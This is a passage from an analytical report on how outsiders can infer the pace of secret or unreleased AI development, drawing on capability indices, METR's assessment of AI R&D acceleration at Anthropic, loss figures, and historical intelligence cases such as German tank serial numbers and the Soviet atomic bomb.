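| An even chance that nothing is ever detectable; otherwise five chances of 30% | 58% | 13% |
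| Twenty independent chances of 15% | 4% | 1% |

In reality the chances would probably not be independent. One security office may protect all five operations, and one decision to keep the model for internal research would remove every opportunity. Five months without a visible result may then be hardly stronger evidence than one. The disclosure lag weakens the evidence further. If three of the five uses come so late in the year that their effects have not yet surfaced, the analyst has had only two chances to see a result, and the probability falls only to 15%.

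The absence of visible results is much more informative about AI that has to be used often and in the open. Seeing nothing after 20 independent chances to detect a programme almost rules it out. An analyst could be fairly confident that a rival had not secretly automated its economy, but could say very little about whether it had a model used only to improve other models.

The starting figure of 20% is also debatable. If it were 50%, the same five chances would leave a probability of 31%. In *additional research for plan a*, a team that has modelled covert AI projects reports that many of its members had different intuitions about them and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

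This problem also arises in the search for spies. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, observes that organisations underestimate how many hostile insiders they have because they mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. The calculation avoids that mistake if the detection rate is right, but the rate is easy to overestimate because analysts learn it mainly from the secret projects they caught, and have no record of those that nobody found.

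False alarms make it harder to interpret what outsiders do see. AI Frontiers gives the example of the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Suppose that each of the five occasions also carries a 5% chance of a false alarm, whether or not the programme exists. Silence is as informative as before, because false alarms make it less likely by the same proportion with or without a programme. But even with no programme, there is a 23% chance of at least one alarm in the year. A single alarm, which would have been proof if there were no false alarms, now raises the analyst's estimate only from 20% to 33%.

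AI may increase the number of false alarms. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but fill it with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more important. If an agency responded by lowering its threshold for an alarm, it would detect more real programmes but also raise more false alarms.

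Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps for when the evidence is inconclusive. The investigating side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or organisation more closely, then demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it could ask for computing clusters to be switched off during the investigation or impose a partial penalty. After one alarm and a 33% estimate, a request for clarification seems about right. But most of these steps need the other state's cooperation, normally under an agreement. A government that suspects an ordinary classified programme can ask about it, but the other state has no duty to answer truthfully.

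## How well public results showed the pace inside AI companies

AI companies provide a way to check this reasoning because, like classified programmes, they hold some models back, but they also sell others that anyone can test. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures for some of the models they had held back. Those figures show how close outsiders' estimates had come to the companies' true pace.

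### Putting many tests on one scale

Measuring pace over several years requires a scale that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, rarely works for both. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so it can only rank the models in between. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a method Ho and colleagues described in December 2025.

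The method gives each model a capability C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The table applies the formula to three OpenAI models, using the capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated and two invented benchmarks with a slope of 4:

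| | Capability | Easier benchmark (D = 2) | Harder benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 59% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |

The easier benchmark separates the two older models well but leaves little room for scores above GPT-5's. The harder one leaves plenty of room but barely distinguishes the older two. Results from models tested on both benchmarks can be used to put them on one scale, so later models can be placed on it even if they are tested only on the harder one.

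In practice, software starts with real scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. The best public models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model. This holds fairly well for general-purpose models, though Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. It would probably hold much less well for a military model trained to do one job, such as reading radar images.

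According to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which combines internal and external benchmarks. Neither index has a natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale like Celsius, where one extra point always means the same increase. Any claim that progress has doubled in speed is therefore a claim about a particular index.

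### Detecting a change of pace

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon an index would reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated scores for a world in which models start improving twice as fast while new benchmarks keep getting harder at a steady rate. They fitted two straight lines to the best models' capabilities, letting the software choose the date where the lines met. They counted a change as an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio. In their main example, the method detected the doubling about three months after it began.

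That result depends on a steady supply of test scores without too much noise. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise from half the normal level to four times the normal level, detection took about four times as long. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did, so one company or secret programme pulling ahead of the rest would be harder to spot.

The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration at all, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that progress has just doubled in speed, and that the method never misses a real doubling. After an alarm, the analyst should believe it with a probability of:

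0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 40%

Ho and colleagues accordingly recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

On real data, Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of two that their own rule required for reporting an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar 90% acceleration at the same date and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Ho and colleagues published their analysis 20 months after the change. Their simulation suggests that observers could have detected it much sooner, but nobody has demonstrated such early detection in real time.

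### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence on a company's hidden pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that now has staff embedded at Anthropic. In May 2026, before it had that access, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI was already substantially speeding up AI research. METR showed that the public report gave readers little reason to rule out this speedup, but did not show that it was happening.

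METR then spent 12 August to 29 October studying the company's internal data. The AI commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and about 15 interviews with key staff. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

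In its main calculation, METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so an outsider who tracked only that compute would have missed it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in the research, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR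 treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster researcher does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The index could overstate or understate progress. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the start of the report, includes METR's reasons. AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where models may be improving fastest, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look impressive. But AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

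Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's own team also disagreed about how to interpret the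 evidence.

A classified programme could allow a similar study. Cleared evaluators could publish a ratio such as 1.9, which would show a change of pace without revealing what the programme's models can do. Much like METR's readers, the public would have a number and a reason to trust the people who calculated it, but could not repeat the work.

### What outsiders would have concluded

In spring 2026, someone who followed only the published scores would probably have seen one impressive model and otherwise ordinary progress. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview, in April, scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of extra progress. But Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the trend. thezvi acknowledges that the public models supported a case that Mythos was a single step up and the pace had not changed.

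A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration look the same until later models arrive. If Anthropic had returned to its old pace after Mythos, its models would have gained another 13.6 points in the following year, compared with about 26 at 1.9 times that pace. Only the next few models could distinguish the two, and Anthropic was keeping some of them private.

Other public measures helped little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics but attributed it to reasoning models, which suggests that the metrics reflected the change of 2024 more than a new one. METR's own public measure, the length of task that a model can complete, was too noisy. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66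 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell how much harder a task it could complete.

Anthropic's own documents gave better clues. In September, the Opus 5.5 system card, a technical report that accompanies the model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 card later put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a reader who trusted the Haiku card would not have been far wrong. But that reader would have relied on the company's analysis of its own private index, and a secret programme has no reason to publish such an analysis.

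In December, Kaplan published AECI scores for three unreleased models, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets beside those of the released ones. They show how quickly the two can diverge:

| | August 2026 | November 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 4.8 |
| Unreleased model | 175.8 | 186.3 | 10.5 |
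| Gap | 1.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

Anthropic's released models improved less than half as much over the three months as its internal models did. Public results understated the company's pace because the disclosure lag was growing. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, since three months is a short period and each score has some error, but the unreleased models' lead was clearly increasing.

Even the index can miss progress that matters inside a company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses an internal-only model, Model 2, that scored just 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, the company had made a large advance since Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8%. thezvi guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a broad range of skills because its purpose was narrower. A military or intelligence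 model might also score modestly on general tests while being excellent at the work its owner wanted.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed internal measures as well, covering how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90% of it. In one week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing power for research and development.

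The 26% figure alone does not show how much faster research went. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the rest, or smaller, because people had to check its work. Repeating the measurement every few months would show how quickly automation was spreading, which could give overseers some warning of a change in pace.

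### When loss and capability disagree

Someone with a company's internal figures could still misjudge its pace by choosing the wrong one. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is the average, across tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A loss of 0.904 is equivalent to always giving the right token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.876 is equivalent to about 42%.

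Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the same models' AECI scores, which 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has easily the lowest pretraining loss of the four models, and the other three are almost identical. o3 scores 12 points above GPT-4.5 on AECI and 22 above GPT-4o. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. This stage can improve a model enormously without changing its pretraining loss, because that loss is measured beforehand.

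Ho and colleagues, using public scores, put the four models in the same order as AECI, Anthropic's private index, so the ranking isn't unique to that index. They scored GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51.

The same effect appears over time in Claude models. Anthropic released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025. All three had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A spy with only the loss figures would have concluded that Anthropic had made no progress in those eight months, when its models' AECI scores had risen at a rate of almost 16 points a year.

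In 2026, by contrast, public results would have understated the pace inside OpenAI. According to 机器之心, METR found in November that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about four to ten times as fast since early in the year, but that growth in their ECI scores had not sped up nearly as much. Pachocki attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the loss curve may be partly an artefact of measurement, but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test data.

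Loss is also hard to compare between companies. In November, Anthropic's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's had 0.732, but these figures don't show which model was better because the companies measured loss on different text, which in OpenAI's case was its own internal code. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model, at 0.819, directly with OpenAI's models only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies split text into tokens in the same way.

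Loss is still useful because developers can measure it before the later stages of training, which can give them early warning of a stronger model, and because it reaches a ceiling more slowly than ordinary benchmarks do. But outsiders judging a secret programme by its results see finished systems, which have been through every stage of training. A capability index is therefore closer to what they want to know, even though loss figures look more precise.

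### How far behind are Chinese models?

The estimated gap between Chinese and American AI depends on whether models are dated by their public release. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI uses public release dates, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, while some evidence suggests that Chinese companies release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months and estimates the true gap at about nine.

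A change in release policy can alter the public gap even if no one's pace changes. If American companies started holding their models back three months longer, the public gap would at first shrink from seven months to four, and China would appear to be catching up.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, starts from computing power instead. According to ChinaTalk, the institute estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should give them a 13-month lead. The institute then estimates that distillation, meaning training on a stronger model's outputs, reduces this lead by about six and a half months. That leaves a gap of six and a half months, close to Epoch AI's seven. But Epoch AI's figure leaves out the unreleased models, so the match supports the institute's estimate less than it seems to. If the true gap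 is nine months, either computing power adds more to the lead than the institute thinks or distillation reduces it less.

Distillation also makes it hard to tell whose progress the scores measure. A Chinese developer that trains on Claude's answers may score well partly because Anthropic has improved Claude. The effect is probably strongest in coding. In February, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies, including about 13 million to MiniMax, which concentrated on coding by AI agents. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding.

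Current scores show only how fast China improves with access to American models. A rival government would also want to know how fast it would improve without that access. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. It does not expect the safeguards to hold completely, but to the extent they do, scores over the next year or so should show more clearly how much Chinese developers had depended on distillation.

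### What a classified programme does not provide

These estimates had errors, but outsiders could make them all because AI companies sell their models, so anyone can give a new model the same questions as the last one. Outsiders have only a handful of results from a classified programme.

The observable results of a classified programme do not come from common tests. In the formula behind the index, a score depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. Analysts know a benchmark's difficulty because many other models have taken it. They have no such comparison for breaking into a particular ministry's network, so an analyst who sees a successful intrusion has to guess how hard it was. If the guess is five points too high, the estimate of the programme's capability will also be five points too high.

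Classified programmes also have no regular releases to make up for the imprecision of a single score. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, a widely tested public model, Epoch AI gives an ECI score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the true figure could be about 4.4 points higher. If a programme's pace doubled from 15 points a year to 30, it would be only 3.75 points above its old trend after three months, and analysts with one score of that quality could miss the change. After six months it would be 7.5 points above, which analysts should be able to detect from a single score, if they had one by then. Analysts following a company can wait a few weeks for its next model, but those following a classified programme might wait a year for another result, without knowing whether it came from the programme's newest system or one it had already replaced.

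## What earlier secret programmes gave away

Analysts had no shared tests for twentieth-century secret programmes either, and their estimates ranged from almost exact to wrong by a factor of about ten. Their clearest success came in the Second World War, when a small group in London used the numbers stamped on captured German tanks to work out how many Germany was building each month.

### Counting German tanks

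German factories numbered their products in order, so that they could trace defects and supply the right spare parts. If a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an enemy captures a few at random, the highest captured number is a minimum for the total. The true total is probably a little higher, because the enemy would have to be lucky to capture the newest tank. The standard estimate is:

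N = m + m/k − 1

Here N is the estimated total, m is the highest serial number seen and k is the number of tanks captured.

Suppose an army captures five tanks, numbered 23, 58, 91, 140 and 165. The estimated total is 165 + 165/5 − 1 = 197. There are 160 unseen numbers below 165, an average of 32 before each captured number, and the formula adds one more gap of that size above 165. With five tanks, a 95% confidence interval runs from 165 to about 300. With 20 tanks and the same highest number, it would run from 165 to about 192.

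Calculating a production rate requires totals from two dates. If later captures show that the factory had reached 350 tanks three months after the first total, it built 153 in that time, or 51 a month.

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the American embassy in London began this work with tyres in early 1943. Tank serial numbers were less regular than the formula requires. The Germans numbered tanks in blocks of 100 and often left the end of a block unused when they changed a design. Among captured Mark II tanks, 42% of the serial numbers fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped. Gearbox numbers were easier to analyse because the gearboxes for each type of tank came from one or two unbroken series.

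After the war, the analysts could compare their estimates with the records of Albert Speer's armaments ministry:

| Tanks a month | German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from other intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The last column gives the combined view of British and American intelligence in August 1942. Prisoners and secret sources had supplied so many contradictory reports that analysts could find support for any figure. They chose figures that seemed reasonable, which after Germany's quick victories in Poland and France meant very large ones.

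Even the serial-number estimates were more accurate for the rate of production than for how fast that rate was rising. Monthly output grew 2.8-fold between the first date and the last according to German records, but only 1.9-fold according to the estimates, because the first estimate was too high and the last slightly too low.

The method could work with very few examples. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies had only two captured Panthers, a newer German tank, but each had dozens of rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. For one tyre maker, the highest mould number among about 20 tyres was 77. The formula gives 80 moulds, the same figure Ruggles and Brodie report. British manufacturers advised on how many tyres a mould could produce, and the analysts concluded that Germany could have been building 270 Panthers a month by February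 1944, close to the true figure of 276.

Many parts also carried dates, which solved the problem of the disclosure lag. If a tank captured in December had parts dated from June to October, its makers had probably assembled it in November. The analysts could therefore measure how long a tank took to reach the front, instead of assuming the delay was constant. By January 1945 they knew how many Panthers Germany had built in November. Their estimates for the V-2 rocket came only about two weeks after the period they covered.

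The first V-2 report put total production at at least 670, when Germany had built 1,900. The Germans had used many early rockets in tests and numbered them in a separate series, so the analysts were counting only the rockets that Germany fired at its enemies. Someone who judges an AI programme by the models it deploys will similarly miss its internal models.

The estimate for the V-1 flying bomb, by contrast, was too high. For June and July 1944, the analysts calculated production of 18,000 bombs, but German factories probably finished no more than 6,000. The analysts had counted components, which were plentiful, but the factories were short of sheet metal for the bodies. An estimate of AI progress based on chips could similarly be too high if a programme has the chips but lacks good training data or skilled staff.

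Estimates also depend on which evidence people collect. The estimates for assault guns, which were mounted on tank chassis, were 71% too low for 1942, mainly because the teams in the field preferred to examine tanks. A separate count of the guns had given roughly the right figure, but the analysts did not adopt it.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms can split without an outside trigger, and he kept trying to follow uranium research after he joined the air force. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing articles on the subject, which they had done regularly before the war. He concluded that foreign governments had made the work secret because they were trying to build an atomic bomb.

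In 1942 Flyorov wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

Flyorov was right about Britain and the United States. American physicists had begun to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940, and they did little to hide it. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and that *The Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, was appearing once a month instead of twice.

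But a reader in Moscow could not have told from the missing papers alone how fast each country's programme was moving. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) write in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* that Britain, Germany and the United States had all classified their nuclear research by the end of 1940. The American project produced a bomb in 1945, while the German one began to stall in 1942 and was effectively out of the race by 1943.

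Missing papers could also mean that nobody was working on the subject. After Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet nuclear research largely stopped, and Kurchatov spent the following months protecting warships from magnetic mines. An American who noticed that Soviet physicists had stopped publishing and reasoned as Flyorov did would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union already had a bomb project.

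Flyorov's inference also came late. He sent his best-known letters more than a year after the papers had disappeared, and Soviet spies had been reporting on foreign bomb research since autumn 1941. The Soviet government ordered its scientists to resume work on uranium on 28 September 1942. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit that decision to both intelligence and advice from scientists, so it is hard to say how much Flyorov's inference contributed.

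### The first Soviet bomb

American analysts later had to estimate the pace of the Soviet project, and did badly. They had far more evidence than Flyorov, as Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows, but their forecasts became less accurate as they refined them:

| Date of estimate | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
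| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these. In August 1945, Stalin had set up a special committee to speed up the project. The test came four years later, whereas the analysts had expected it to take nearly eight.

A calculation from June 1947 shows where the analysts went wrong. They judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The United States had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to its first bomb test. At that pace from June 1947, the Soviet Union would have a bomb in January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

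The pace the analysts borrowed was almost exactly right. The Soviet Union started its first reactor in December 1946 and tested its first bomb 32 months later. The analysts' worst case was several months too late because they had misjudged how far the project had already progressed. Their "most probable" date was much further off because they also assumed that a uranium shortage would slow the project.

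They had good evidence against that assumption. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear work, to extract uranium metal from ore, and shipping documents showed some of it going to a known uranium plant near Moscow. From these deliveries, the CIA calculated that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

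The analysts discounted that calculation because pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore. In fact it was already mining new deposits in the Urals. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, may have trusted survey data more than reports from spies. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which the CIA's director sent to President Truman in July 1948, also mentions a claim that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer. Even if that was true, a leader's impatience is poor evidence that a project is moving slowly.

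The Americans needed only three and a half weeks after the bomb exploded to establish what had happened. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on special filters (Burr, 2009). The dust triggered the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the first 111. The Air Force sent up more planes, the Navy tested rainwater, and British aircraft sampled the same air mass as it passed north of Scotland. Scientists concluded from the mixture of radioactive elements that the bomb had used plutonium and had exploded between 27 and 30 August. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

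The many false alarms did little harm because the Air Force could check each alert with new samples. Luck also helped, since the system had begun routine operation only that spring. Intelligence analysts outside this work were slower. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, the CIA issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb.

Radioactive dust showed when the first Soviet bomb exploded, but not how quickly others would follow. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The Americans had earlier underestimated the speed of the Soviet project, and now they overestimated it. According to the Wilson Center's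 *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, they were surprised again in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb.

Analysts couldn't tell from the dust whose ideas had gone into the bomb, either. Burr estimates that spies inside the American project saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate about one year. An analyst who judged the speed of Soviet science by its progress from 1945 to 1949 would therefore have overestimated how fast it could develop a weapon that nobody had built before. Chinese AI developers' use of American models raises the same difficulty today.

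### What a cipher and a piece of malware revealed

Outsiders can sometimes learn about a secret programme from something it helped to make. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a method of scrambling messages that IBM designed in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA. The US government published it in 1975 and adopted it for unclassified government data in 1977. Anyone could read the design, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen its eight substitution tables, which replace short strings of bits with others.

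Many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the DES tables so that it could read other people's messages. Evidence against this came in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher. Patterns that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key. Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted this attack surprisingly well, and that small changes to the tables usually made it much weaker.

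The obvious explanation was that the designers had known about the attack. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, confirmed this in 1994. The IBM team had known of the attack by 1974 but kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the technique.

The evidence had therefore been public for 15 years before anyone outside could interpret it. In the meantime, many experts had mistaken a sign of strength for a sign of sabotage. They were more justified in worrying about the key. They had thought from the start that 56 bits might be too short, and the NSA had wanted it even shorter.

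In 1993 the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui described a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis. The tables offered no special protection against it, so the designers had probably not anticipated it, though they could have known about it and left the weakness in place. Either way, outsiders could infer from DES roughly what IBM and the NSA knew at one date, but not whether their lead was growing.

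Outsiders were much quicker with Flame, a spying program that security researchers found on computers in Iran and elsewhere in May 2012. Flame could pass as an official Windows update because its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate by attacking MD5, a function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers only the fingerprint, so a signature on a harmless file also fits a harmful file with the same fingerprint.

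Academic researchers had publicly demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2008. Within days of Flame's discovery, Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, analysed the forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. The certificate dated from early 2010, a little over two years before the variant was disclosed.

Stevens could work quickly because academics already understood this family of attacks, whereas with DES they had to invent the attack first. His finding shows that Flame's makers had done their own cryptographic research by 2010, but a new variant of a known attack is not evidence of a large lead. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together, but it based this on unnamed officials, not on anything in the code.

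### GCHQ and Biopreparat

Some secret programmes gave outsiders nothing to study. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. The technique, public-key cryptography, now protects most internet traffic. American academics invented it independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three MIT researchers published a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977.

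GCHQ revealed its own work only in December 1997, 27 years after Ellis's discovery. Diffie had heard a rumour and visited Ellis in the early 1980s, but Ellis would not discuss it. The work left almost no other public sign, because GCHQ had made little use of the invention. The computers of the time were slow, and the agency already had ways of distributing keys to its users.

This is the historical case that most resembles a model kept for internal research. GCHQ had gained a capability that had no visible effect, so the argument from results failed at its first premise. Someone comparing secret and public cryptography in 1977 would have concluded that academics were ahead in this area, although GCHQ had reached the same method four years earlier. But the lead was worth little to GCHQ, and academics and companies developed the idea much further.

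Outsiders misjudged Biopreparat even though it had thousands of staff and large factories. The Soviet Union set it up in the early 1970s as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and secretly used it to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined, prohibited this from 1975.

Its buildings were visible to satellites, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. The most revealing physical trace came from another part of the Soviet programme, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Anthrax escaped from it in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was not able to interview families and map the victims until the 1990s. The team found that most victims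 had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, when the programme was about 15 years old. He described an operation about ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people. The two men's accounts largely agreed, although defectors can exaggerate their own importance.

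### What an AI programme would give away

These cases differ mainly in the kind of evidence that outsiders had. An AI programme would supply some kinds but not others:

| Evidence | Best example | What outsiders could learn | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many numbered products | German tanks | Output each month | Chips or drones, but not models |
| Distinctive physical traces | The Soviet test | The date and type of one result | None known for a model's capability |
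| Objects open to study | DES and Flame | What the makers knew by a certain date | Malware, captured software or a stolen model |
| Missing publications | Flyorov's inference | That a secret effort probably existed | Unpublished AI research |
| Insiders | Biopreparat | The programme's size and purpose | Staff who leak or defect |

Only the tank analysts successfully measured a rate, and it was a rate of production. From serial numbers they could work out how many Panthers Germany was building, but not when it would have a better tank. For an AI programme, the question is how fast the models are improving. Counting copies of a model would not help answer it, because they are all equally capable and cost almost nothing to make. The serial-number method would work well for counting drones that carry AI, but it would not show how fast that AI was improving.

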